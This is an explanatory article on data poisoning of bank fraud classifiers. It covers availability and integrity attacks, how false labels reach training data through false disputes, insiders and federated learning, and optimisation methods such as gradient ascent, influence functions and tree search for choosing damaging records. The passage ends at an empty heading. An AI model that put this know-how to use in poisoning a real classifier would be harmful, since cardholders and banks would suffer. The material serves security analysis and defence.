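# Data poisoning of financial fraud classifiers: availability attacks, false-alarm surges and robust training

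## What is a poisoning attack on a fraud classifier, and when is it an availability attack?

A fraud classifier is a model that scores each payment by how likely it is to be fraudulent. Banks and payment firms train these models on past transactions and retrain them periodically, because fraud and the habits of honest customers both change. Data poisoning means corrupting the training records so that the next model works worse, or works as the attacker wants. The poisoning is an availability attack if the attacker aims to degrade the classifier for its users in general, until the bank can no longer rely on it. The retrained model flags far more legitimate transactions than the old one did. Cardholders would probably notice this false-alarm surge as a run of declined payments.

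Most published attacks on fraud detectors aim to get fraud accepted. The terms that distinguish these attacks from availability attacks come from spam filtering and network intrusion detection, and some have changed meaning since 2006.

### From payment to training record

When a customer makes a €60 card payment to an online shop, the bank's system turns it into a row of features (the amount, the type of merchant, the hour, the device, and how these compare with the card's recent use). The classifier then returns a score, say 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Payments that score below a threshold chosen by the bank, say 0.8, go through. The bank blocks payments that score above it or holds them for review. In an annex on its workshops with banks, the European Central Bank (ECB) describes fraud models that run in real time and raise alerts for investigators to follow up.

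The bank labels the €60 payment after it goes through. It records the payment as fraud if the cardholder disputes it or an investigator finds something wrong, and normally as legitimate if nobody objects. At the next retraining, the payment's features and label go into a large training set, and the training procedure minimizes the model's total error across all the records. A false label on this one record shifts the model only slightly in the wrong direction, so an attacker needs many such records or has to choose them well.

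Accounts differ on how much of this cycle is automated. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes pipelines that retrain continuously, block transactions automatically and reuse model outputs as future inputs, so that a small error from training can persist. By contrast, *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which 13 banks spoke to their supervisors, and none of those banks lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment. Poisoning is still possible when a bank trains a new model on its recent records and tests it before release, because the model learns from whatever those records contain. But the pause between training and release gives someone a chance to inspect the result.

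The 13 banks mainly use models built from decision trees for both fraud detection and credit scoring, and they use neural networks mainly for fraud detection. Only a few reported applying their data management standards effectively to AI models, though those standards might catch corrupted records. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample and, for a wider view, use the ECB's supervisory data on the large banks it oversees, which numbered 107 in 2023 and 110 in 2024. The share of these banks using AI for fraud detection rose between the two years. In a speech in February 2026, the ECB, speaking of AI in general, said it was becoming part of banks' day-to-day operations and was no longer confined to specialist modelling teams.

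### Counting errors when fraud is rare

Suppose a bank scores 100,000 payments, of which 1,000, or 1%, are fraudulent. The table gives invented counts for three classifiers.

| Classifier | Fraud flagged | Fraud missed | Legitimate flagged | Legitimate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working model | 800 | 200 | 990 | 98,010 |
| Model that flags nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99,000 |
| Working model after a false-alarm surge | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 94,050 |

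The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate transactions that the classifier flags, which is 990 out of 99,000, or 1%, for the working model. Recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that it flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, here 800 out of 1,790, or about 45%. Even an FPR of 1% gives this bank more false alarms than true ones, because it has 99 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

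Accuracy, the share of all payments that a model gets right, is 98.8% for the working model and 99% for the model that flags nothing. A bank that chose between them by accuracy would therefore choose the model that catches no fraud.

The last row has the same recall as the first, but the FPR has risen from 1% to 5% and precision has dropped to about 14%. An investigator who used to find fraud in nearly half of all alerts now finds it in about one in seven. Accuracy has fallen only four points, to just under 95%, although the bank now stops five times as many honest payments. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that availability poisoning usually shows in standard performance metrics because the damage is large. They list accuracy among those metrics, along with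 precision and recall, but accuracy is a poor one to watch when only 1% of records are fraud.

### Poisoning and evasion

Someone with a stolen card can get past a fraud classifier without altering its training data. They keep the amounts small, buy from the kinds of shop the cardholder uses, and spread the purchases over several days, so that each purchase scores below the threshold. This is called evasion, where the attacker shapes a transaction so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model.

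Poisoning corrupts the classifier's training records, so it has no effect until the bank retrains. After that, it can change the scores of payments that don't involve the attacker. Evasion causes errors only on the fraudster's own transactions, so it can't make the classifier fail for everyone else.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, distinguished causative attacks, which alter the training process through its data, from exploratory attacks, which probe or analyse the finished model without altering training. They also reserved the word "attack" for attempts against the learning system, and called attempts against the computers it protects "intrusions". The same distinction is useful for fraud, because a fraudulent payment is not in itself an attack on the classifier that scores it.

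The simplest form of poisoning is label flipping, which changes a record's label from legitimate to fraud, or the reverse, and leaves its features unchanged. Other forms add invented records or alter the features of real ones. An attacker who can submit transactions but cannot control their labels is more limited, and Vassilev and colleagues treat that case separately as clean-label poisoning.

### Integrity or availability

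Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by the harm they do as well as by their route. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, which in a bank means fraud is accepted as legitimate. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable", as they put it in 2006. Their example is an intrusion detector that rejects so many legitimate web connections that the administrator has to switch it off.

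Four years later, the same group narrowed the idea in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). The paper ties integrity attacks to false negatives and describes availability attacks as causing denial of service, "usually via false positives". Both senses remained in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives the 2006 definition in its list of terms and, a few paragraphs later, explains it in terms of benign inputs that the filter wrongly blocks.

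Huang and colleagues give the example of an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns a spam score for each word from the messages it has seen. The attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. The filter trains on them as spam, which raises the score of every word in the dictionary. Legitimate mail consists of such words, so it starts landing in the spam folder. Huang and colleagues suggest that a user who keeps losing real mail will probably disable the filter and then see the spammer's advertisements. A business owner might also use the attack to keep a competitor from receiving orders by email. A bank facing a flood of false alarms is unlikely to turn its classifier off, but it may raise the threshold until investigators can cope, which would let through some fraud that the old threshold would have caught. An availability attack can therefore help fraudsters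 too, even though it directly affects honest customers.

NIST's current definition of an availability breakdown is based on disruption to the service rather than on prediction errors. Vassilev and colleagues define it as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. This includes attacks that cause no wrong predictions, such as queries designed to make a model slow and expensive to run. For attacks through the training data, Vassilev and colleagues describe availability poisoning as indiscriminate degradation of the model on all samples. They classify poisoning aimed at a few chosen samples as an integrity attack.

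The two schemes classify a case that matters in payments differently. Suppose a merchant poisons a bank's records so that the next model trained on them blocks purchases at a rival shop. In the scheme of Barreno and colleagues, this is a targeted availability attack because it makes the system unusable for one person or service, whereas in NIST's scheme it is targeted poisoning, which counts as an integrity violation.

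Here, "availability attack" means poisoning meant to degrade the classifier for users in general, so that they can no longer rely on it, and "integrity attack" means an attack meant to get particular fraudulent transactions accepted while the system otherwise seems to work. Poisoning the classifier to block a single shop fits neither definition. It causes false positives, as an availability attack would, but a successful experiment on one shop does not show whether the same attacker could disrupt payments for the whole customer base.

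Both false alarms and missed fraud count towards an availability attack in this sense, as they did in 2006. A model that misses half of all fraud, whoever commits it, is no longer reliable. This can make availability attacks hard to distinguish from integrity attacks. Vassilev and colleagues' examples of availability poisoning include an attack on detectors in industrial plants, in which the attacker imitates faulty sensors during training so that real attacks later go unnoticed. That aim looks more like the aim of an integrity attack. Fraud experiments that report only a fall in recall after poisoning have the same problem, because both kinds of attack can lower recall. A rise in the FPR across ordinary legitimate traffic is stronger evidence that the classifier has become worse for everyone.

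### What the attacker knows, and how much the attacker can change

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data, the type of model and its settings. Someone on the bank's own modelling team would come close. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, like a cardholder who sees only whether a payment goes through. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and might have similar data and know which features the bank computes without ever having seen the model. Vassilev and colleagues list finance among the fields where knowledge of the features matters, because banks extract features from raw transactions before training a model.

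Much of the theory assumes a stronger attacker than most banks are likely to meet. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies a standard type of classifier, assumes the attacker has the learner's actual training data, and describes this as generally unrealistic. It justifies the assumption on the grounds that the result is a worst case and that a real attacker could use a substitute data set drawn from the same source. Barreno and colleagues argued similarly in 2010, following the usual principle in computer security that it is safer to overestimate an attacker. This is sensible for testing a defence, but it makes damage figures from white-box experiments closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

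The other limit on the attacker is the poisoning budget, the number or share of training records that the attacker can add or change. Knowledge and budget can partly replace each other. Label flipping needs no knowledge of the model, but Vassilev and colleagues note that an availability attack using it may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples. Methods that calculate which records would do the most damage may require white-box access.

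In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. That figure does not carry over unchanged to fraud classifiers. SpamBayes scores each word separately and then combines the scores, so a message full of common words damages the scores of all those words at once. The decision trees that many banks use have no such direct weakness.

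The same percentage of attack data can also make up a much larger share of a class when that class is rare. Huang and colleagues show the SpamBayes results for a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, so a 1% attack adds about 100 messages to 5,000 genuine spam messages. In a set of 10,000 transactions with 1% fraud, a 1% attack would add about 100 false fraud records to 100 real ones, and half of the model's fraud examples would come from the attacker. It would also double the bank's recorded fraud rate, which is hard to overlook.

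## How do corrupted records reach a bank's training data?

To get false fraud records into a training set, an attacker needs payments that the bank will store and a way to make the bank mislabel them. Anyone with a card can make the payments. The labels are harder to control because they depend on what cardholders, investigators and other institutions report over the following weeks.

| Source | Who sets the features | Who sets the label | When the label arrives | What limits an outsider |
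|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed payments | The payer chooses the amount, time and shop; the bank calculates the rest | The bank, as legitimate by default | After about a month | The sheer number of ordinary payments |
| Disputes and chargebacks | The payer and the bank | The cardholder makes a claim and the bank records it | Days to two months | Attackers can dispute payments only on accounts they control |
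| Investigators' decisions | The payer and the bank | The investigator, after calling the cardholder | Often within days | The bank chooses which payments to check |
| Data shared between institutions | The institution that handled the payment | Mostly the cardholder's bank | After someone notices the fraud | The same limits as for disputes |
| Outside vendors | Merchants and the vendor | Banks and card networks, sometimes the vendor | Depends on who reports | The size of the vendor's data |
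| Federated learning | Each member institution | Each member institution | Each member's own delay | The attacker must control a member or its data |
| Insiders | Staff who maintain the feature calculations | Staff who can edit labels | At once | An outsider would need a staff member's access |

### Payments that nobody disputes

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a fraud system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. A card payment first has to pass security checks and fixed blocking rules. If it passes, the system authorises it and stores it in a database. After storing the payment, the system calculates features that compare it with the card's history, such as the customer's average weekly spending, and then runs the classifier.

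The payer therefore controls only part of the record. A fraudster who wanted a record with a particular weekly average would have to make a week of purchases.

Most payments never reach an investigator. They enter the training set labelled legitimate if no one disputes them within a set period (Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give one month as an example). This label is wrong whenever a cardholder overlooks a fraud, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements.

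In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) doubt that outsiders can achieve much by this route. They argue that fraud training sets are generally not available online, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly inject enough transactions to affect a model, because a production system handles so many payments each day. They therefore concentrate on evasion.

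In one analysis, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 54 million online card payments made over ten months, or about 5.4 million a month. About 0.2% of the payments in their data were fraudulent. At that volume, an attacker would need roughly 55,000 payments to supply 1% of a month's records, which supports the sceptics. But a month would contain only about 10,800 frauds, so about 1,200 false fraud labels would make up a tenth of that month's fraud examples while adding just 0.02% to its total records. That is still a lot of false labels for an outsider to obtain, but the volume of ordinary payments is no longer much of an obstacle.

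The training method can widen this gap. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Because fraud is rare, they train each of 100 trees on all the fraud records and a random sample of about as many legitimate ones. A legitimate payment falsely labelled as fraud is therefore used to train every tree, while a fraud that the bank has labelled legitimate has only about a 1 in 500 chance of being used to train any given tree.

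### Disputes, chargebacks and phone calls

In online shopping, the usual fraud label is the chargeback. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) defines it as a return of funds to the cardholder that the card-issuing bank initiates. The label arrives late because the cardholder must first notice the payment and then dispute it.

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured a related delay on a working system, the time between the first fraud on a card and the bank blocking it. The bank blocked only 1% of the compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days, although cardholders sometimes took weeks to report a fraud that the system had missed. Manapat explains in the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* that a dispute at the payment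 company Stripe may take two months to arrive, so Stripe left a 60-day buffer between the latest data it used and the day it trained its fraud models.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait a "blind period" and notes that regulated firms' checks before release add further delay. Someone who poisons the data through disputes may therefore wait months for any effect. The bank also cannot properly measure a new model's errors until the labels for its decisions come in.

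Investigators supply labels faster. They call the cardholder about a flagged payment and mark it as genuine or fraudulent. They typically check the card's other recent payments too, so one call can produce several labels. These labels are unrepresentative of payments as a whole, because investigators have time for only a few alerts a day and the existing classifier selects those alerts for looking like fraud.

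Dal Pozzolo and colleagues deal with this by training two classifiers, one on the investigators' labels and one on the older, delayed labels, and combining their estimates of the probability of fraud:

P(fraud) = α · P_investigators + (1 − α) · P_delayed

With α set to 0.5, the investigators' labels determine half of the final score even though they are a small fraction of the data. A false answer given to an investigator could therefore do more harm than a false dispute filed a month later. An outsider would find this hard to exploit because the bank decides whom to call.

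### Customers who file false disputes

Some customers already give banks false fraud labels by disputing legitimate purchases. Visa calls this friendly fraud, or first-party misuse, and says cardholders often do it to get a refund while keeping the goods, but sometimes by accident. If the bank records such a purchase as fraud, the next classifier learns from a legitimate payment with the wrong label.

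Nobody seems to know how common friendly fraud is. In Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report*, merchants estimate that it makes up 43.8% of their chargebacks. Chargebacks911, which sells help with chargebacks, calls this estimate optimistic, citing a figure of 75% from Visa and 86% from its own data. Mastercard, citing a 2026 white paper it produced with the research firm Javelin, reports that 77% of merchants think disputing a payment has become too easy. But *The evolution of first-party misuse*, which Witten wrote for Visa's dispute business Verifi, cites a 2025 merchant survey that found significant declines.

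These figures don't measure how often fraud labels are false. Most come from companies that sell ways to fight chargebacks, and the figures include some disputes over goods that the customer says never arrived, which a careful bank would not record as card fraud. They still suggest that banks train on some false fraud labels even when nobody is attacking the model, so a modest number of deliberate ones could be hard to pick out.

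Merchants can contest a false dispute. Datos Insights' *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (2025) reports that 93% of merchants using Compelling Evidence 3.0, Visa's scheme for submitting evidence, find it effective at avoiding liability. Relatively few financial institutions have adopted the card networks' schemes. A merchant who wins the case gets the money back, but the wrong label stays in the bank's training data unless the bank also corrects it.

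### Payments that never get a true label

When a bank blocks a payment, the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the bank never learns whether the payment was honest. Manapat describes a payment company that trains a model, lets it block payments for a year, and then trains a successor in the same way on newer data. The second model does much worse, both in validation and in use, because the first has removed from the data many of the payments that the second needed to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat rejects this as the explanation for so large a drop.

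The same mechanism could prolong a poisoning attack. Suppose a poisoned classifier starts blocking legitimate late-night purchases of electronics. Most of those purchases would otherwise have gone undisputed and entered the training set as legitimate. The next training set therefore has few legitimate examples of that kind to balance the frauds, and the classifier trained on it may keep blocking such purchases even after the bank has deleted the false records.

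How much evidence a classifier destroys about its own mistakes depends on whether it can block payments. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, only the fixed rules block payments before authorisation, and those payments never enter the database. The classifier scores payments that have already gone through, so each of them can still get a label. A classifier that blocks payments in real time, as Stripe's does, destroys much more of this evidence.

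Stripe let a small random share of high-scoring payments through to see what happened. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold, and the company lets 5% of those, or 5,000, through. If 1,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be legitimate, then about 20,000 of the 100,000 probably were too. The company is therefore blocking around 19,000 legitimate payments, a number it could not otherwise have estimated from its own records.

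In training, each payment let through this way stands for others that were blocked, so its weight is one divided by its chance of being let through. A 5% chance gives a weight of 20. Stripe later varied the chance with the score, letting through more payments near the threshold and perhaps one in 1,000 of those with the highest scores. A payment let through at that rate would have a weight of 1,000. This weighting corrects for the gap in the data, but it also makes the labels on a few records extremely influential. If a customer falsely disputed a payment with a weight of 1,000, the error would count 1,000 times.

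### Can an outsider change a label?

Researchers disagree about how corrupted records reach the training data. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, a Politecnico di Milano study by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, simulates attacks on bank-transfer data and assumes that the attacker has "no label influence". The attacker makes transfers from victims' accounts, choosing the amount and time, and must predict how the bank will label them. Staff usually review only the transfers that the system flags, so a fraudulent transfer that escapes notice enters the training data as legitimate.

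In F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action*, Samuel Marchal argues that outsiders can change labels. His example is an online shop whose classifier predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. The shop labels unpaid orders as fraud. An attacker could place orders and pay for only some of them. Paying late would change an order's label from fraudulent to legitimate, and a complaint to customer support might get an old label overwritten. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* presents the same argument to a trade audience and adds no case from a real shop.

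Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the two kinds of label. Customers of F-Secure's shop control the label directly, because the label is whether they pay. Some businesses do face this abuse, and Stripe mentions customers who deliberately leave an invoice unpaid. But paying late would not poison a bank's card classifier, because a shop normally gets its money through the card system whether or not the cardholder pays the monthly bill on time, and a late bill is a credit problem rather than card fraud.

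The point about customer support carries over better. A dispute is a request to the bank's customer service, and the bank often has little evidence beyond the cardholder's word. The Milan assumption is reasonable for a thief using someone else's account, since the thief cannot stop the victim from complaining. It is too strong for attackers who use their own accounts or those of accomplices, because as cardholders they can dispute payments they made themselves.

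The Milan route adds frauds labelled as legitimate, which helps later frauds get accepted, so Paladini and colleagues classify their attack as an integrity violation. False disputes add legitimate-looking payments labelled as fraud. An availability attack that works through false alarms needs this second kind of record, which is hard to produce. The bank immediately blocks any card it believes a fraudster has used, and a customer who keeps reporting fraud is likely to attract attention. An attacker would need many accounts because each could supply only a few false labels.

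### Records from outside the bank

Banks and payment companies also learn from each other's fraud reports. A Stripe page archived in March 2021 lists TC40 and SAFE reports among the data Stripe uses to spot fraudulent charges before a dispute arrives. Banks use these reports to notify Visa and Mastercard of fraud on their cards. The reports provide labels sooner, but the labels still depend on the cardholder. If a customer lies to one bank and the bank passes the claim on, every company that trains on the report receives the same false label.

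An outside vendor is another source of features. For its custom fraud models, Stripe invites merchants to submit their own data, such as product catalogues, customers' loyalty status and measures of behaviour, and combines these with data from its wider network. A bank that buys a fraud score from such a vendor may be unable to see the records behind it. The vendor's scale offers some protection. Stripe trains on data from millions of businesses, so a few bad records from one merchant would usually have little effect. A model customised for a single merchant might be less protected.

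Federated learning lets several banks train one model without pooling their transactions. Each bank computes an update to the model's parameters from its own data and sends only that update to a central server, which combines it with the others. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks in which a participant sends manipulated updates. Some gradually degrade the shared model by pushing it in the wrong direction over many rounds or by altering a few influential parameters. Others plant a trigger that makes the model treat chosen transactions differently, which is closer to an integrity attack. A bank with clean records can therefore end up with a worse model because of another member. The server never sees the transactions, so it cannot check the labels behind an update. An ordinary cardholder cannot send an update but can still influence a member's labels by disputing transactions.

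Insiders face the fewest technical obstacles. An investigator who enters decisions, or an engineer who maintains the label table, can change a record without making a payment, filing a dispute or waiting a month. Paladini and colleagues assume that the institution assigns the labels, but this does not protect against an attacker who works there. Zeng and colleagues include random label corruption among the attacks studied on fraud data. This attack requires access to the label of any record in the set, which an employee is more likely to have than a customer, who can affect only a few accounts.

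### Card testing and later declines

In card testing, fraudsters try stolen card numbers in bulk to find out which still work. They use scripts to attempt very small payments, or to save the cards on a shop's website, and then use or resell the valid ones. Stripe tracked a wave of card testing between February and August 2022 and blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak.

According to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, the many failed payments from card testing can hurt a shop's reputation with card issuers, making all its transactions look riskier. Issuers may then decline more of its legitimate payments, even after the testing has stopped. A shop can accidentally cause a similar reaction by retrying failed payments too aggressively.

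This resembles a false-alarm surge, but it isn't good evidence of poisoning. Stripe doesn't say that the issuers' classifiers had learned from the failed payments. An unchanged model could have been using a shop's recent decline rate as a feature, or an issuer could have tightened a rule by hand. Showing poisoning would require training models with and without the card-testing records and testing them on the same honest payments. The fraudsters also have a different aim from someone mounting an availability attack. They want to find working cards, and the declines that follow are a side effect concentrated on particular shops.

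Card testing can still corrupt training data. Cardholders are less likely to notice a tiny payment, and saving a card usually leaves nothing on the statement. Successful tests may therefore go undisputed and, under the default rule, count as legitimate. Stripe warns merchants that revenue from card testing can look like good new customers in their data. The card networks supply no labels for card testing, so Stripe had to develop its own way of labelling it before it could train a model to detect individual attempts. During the same wave, it cut the time to launch an upgraded model from a day or two to an hour or less. Faster updates help a company keep up with fraudsters, but they leave less time to notice bad records before a model is trained on them.

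### Surveys and confirmed cases

The industry surveys cited above cover chargebacks and friendly fraud, but they are of little use for estimating how often attackers poison fraud classifiers. A customer who wants to avoid paying for a purchase and an attacker who wants to corrupt the model would file the same dispute. A bank would need evidence of intent or of coordination between accounts to tell them apart.

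The public evidence for deliberate poisoning is also thin. Paladini and colleagues, who believed their 2023 work was the first on poisoning in fraud detection, injected synthetic frauds into real bank data. Marchal used a small set of generated data points. The 2022 card-testing wave was real, but Stripe describes it as an effort to check stolen cards. None of the three is a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a bank's fraud model. Such a case might well stay private, since a bank has reasons not to publicise a weakness in its fraud controls and may be unable to tell an attack from a bad month of disputes. But without documented incidents, a vendor's estimate of the money lost to poisoned fraud models is unsupported.

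## How are poisoned records chosen to do the most damage?

The simplest attack flips the labels of randomly chosen records. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, note that this takes a large share of wrong labels, which may make the victim suspicious. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, flipped up to 10% of training labels and left random flipping out of their results because it did so little damage at that level.

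The damage done by a single poisoned record can depend heavily on which record the attacker chooses, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank's legitimate payments average €40 and its ten known frauds average €400, and it flags every payment above the midpoint, €220. Adding one €40 payment falsely labelled as fraud lowers the average fraud to about €367 and the threshold to about €204. Adding one €10,000 payment with the same false label instead raises the average fraud to about €1,273 and the threshold to about €656, so the bank also misses every fraud between €220 and €656.

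### The attacker's optimisation problem

With a real classifier, the attacker must work out in advance how training will respond to the poison. Researchers write this as a bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The version below closely follows the definition that Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, give for attacks that add records:

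Choose S_p to maximise (1/|V|) · Σ ℓ(θ̂; x, y), summed over the records (x, y) in V,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over the records in S_c and S_p together,

subject to |S_p| ≤ ε · |S_c| and S_p ⊆ C.

Here x is a payment's features and y is its label. S_c is the clean training set, and S_p is the set of poisoned records. Vertical bars denote the number of records in a set. The model's parameters, such as the weight it puts on each feature, are θ, and θ̂ is the values the bank's training produces. The loss ℓ grows as the model's score for a payment moves away from the correct label. V is a set of clean payments on which the attacker measures the damage. The poisoning budget ε is a fraction of the clean records, and C is the set of records the attacker can submit.

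Suya and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the highest possible error rate. Practical attacks usually maximise a loss function instead, because it changes gradually while the number of errors changes in jumps.

Availability and integrity attacks differ in the choice of V. For an availability attack, V has to represent customers' payments in general, while for an integrity attack it can consist of the few frauds that the attacker wants accepted.

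In payments, C is smaller than it might appear from the formula, because the bank calculates many of the features itself. C shrinks further if the bank discards outliers before training, because poisoned records may then have to pass that filter too. F-Secure suggests that an attacker could calculate the best value for every feature of an order and then place that order. This would be easier with a shop's order form than with a bank's card records.

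Trying every possible attack is impractical. Calzavara and colleagues calculate that there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten labels to flip out of 1,000. A related problem, in targeted attacks, is finding the fewest flips that change one chosen prediction. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that this problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known efficient method always solves it.

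Attackers therefore settle for approximate answers, which can still do far more damage than flipping labels at random. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a method by Paudice and colleagues that chooses which labels to flip to maximise the model's loss. It multiplied the error rate by 6.0 on handwritten digits, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast cancer data. The attacker in those tests knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm.

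### Gradient ascent and influence functions

If the attacker can also adjust the features of a poisoned record, they can make it more damaging step by step. Suppose the record is a €300 payment falsely labelled as fraud. If raising the amount slightly would increase the retrained model's loss on V, the attacker raises it, recalculates and repeats. Gradient ascent does this for all the features at once, moving the record in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

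Calculating that direction is the difficult part. Moving the record changes θ̂, which in turn changes the loss on V, so the attacker needs to know how the outcome of training depends on one record.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked out how to choose the most damaging records for a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM fits a boundary with a wide margin between two classes, and only the records on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary determine its position. As long as the same records stay in each of these positions, moving a poisoned record shifts the boundary smoothly, and the attacker can calculate the shift with a formula.

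The attack starts by copying a record from one class and giving it the other class's label. It then moves the record a small fixed distance along the gradient of the loss on V, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss stops rising by more than a set amount. This finds a local peak, which may not be the highest one.

Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s against 1s, with only 100 training images. In their example runs, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with a random image whose label had been flipped, and optimising that image made it much more damaging than the label flip alone. As the attack progressed, the mislabelled 7 began to look like a 1.

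The experiment was influential, but its numbers depend on the tiny training set. Suya and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for using heavily reduced versions of such data. They ran four later attacks on the task of telling 1s from 7s, with a poisoning budget of 3%. The best attack raised a linear SVM's error from 1.2% to 3.6%.

Updating the model after every step becomes expensive when the training set is large. Influence functions avoid this by estimating the effect of adding a record z from the model that already exists:

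change in loss on V ≈ −(1/n) · g_V · H⁻¹ · g_z

Here n is the number of training records. The gradients g_V and g_z measure how the average loss on V and the loss on the candidate record z change with the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from θ̂. The estimate is large and positive when fitting z would move the parameters in a direction that harms predictions on V. An attacker can use it to rank many candidates without retraining the model for each one.

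This is a local approximation, so it becomes less reliable when a large batch of poisoned records changes the model substantially. Cinà and colleagues say that attacks based on influence functions are limited to relatively small models because they have the same computational complexity as the 2012 method.

Training a neural network has no exact solution to differentiate. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that runs several training steps and then works backwards through them to get an approximate gradient. The method used so much memory that its developers created one poisoned record at a time, and applied it only to a single-layer network.

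### Poisoning decision trees

Many banks use decision trees, which have no gradient to follow. A tree sorts payments with yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is at most €150. Changing a poisoned payment from €120 to €121 will usually leave the trained tree's predictions unchanged, but a slightly larger change may make training choose a different test and alter many predictions at once. The loss on V is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) addresses the same problem in evasion attacks by replacing the gradient with a discrete search.

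Attackers can also get around the lack of gradients by using a substitute model. The attacker collects similar data, trains a model that does have gradients, optimises the poison against it and submits the result to the real system. According to Cinà and colleagues, Demontis and colleagues showed that poison can transfer in this way. Goldblum and colleagues report that poisoned images made on substitute networks also worked against a commercial Google service, although those attacks targeted particular images. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses a neural network as a substitute for a random forest, but again for evasion rather than poisoning.

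None of these results shows that availability poisoning transfers to a bank's tree ensemble. F-Secure's demonstration gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the optimal poison differed between two models trained on the same data. Logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, was most sensitive to points far from the class they were labelled as. For an SVM with a curved boundary, the most damaging points were more scattered. An attacker who picks the wrong kind of substitute model could therefore waste many of the poisoned records.

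Calzavara and colleagues attack the trees directly by search. A plain greedy search flips one label, retrains the tree, records the loss of accuracy, restores the label and tries the next. After testing every record, it keeps the most damaging flip and starts again. For 500 flips in a set of 5,000 records, this can require training 2.5 million trees.

The Timber method saves time because flipping one label rarely changes the tests near the top of a tree. It works out which branch the flip could affect and retrains only that branch. On a spam dataset with 10% of the labels flipped, the plain search took almost seven hours and Timber took just over three. A faster version, which accepts the first damaging flip it finds, took under 15 minutes.

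The researchers measured the damage to small random forests with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the Musk2 dataset, flipping 10% of the labels with the faster version cut the score from 0.88 to 0.34. The best method that ignored how the trees learn cut it to 0.49.

These are availability attacks on tabular data, but it would be hard to poison as large a share of the records at a bank. Timber's attacker knows everything about the training process and can flip any label in the positive class. If that class were fraud and made up 1% of the records, flipping 1% of the training set would mean relabeling every fraud example the bank had, and anyone able to do that would almost certainly be an insider.

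Gradient-boosted trees are harder to attack this way. A random forest trains each tree independently, but in boosting each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so a flipped label can alter the whole sequence. Calzavara and colleagues say their shortcut doesn't readily extend to boosting. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) adapts methods that estimate how much each training record influences a model's predictions. The fastest, BoostIn, matched or beat existing work while running about 10,000 times faster. It was built to explain predictions, but an attacker could presumably use its ranking of records to decide which labels to flip.

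### Do simple models suffer more?

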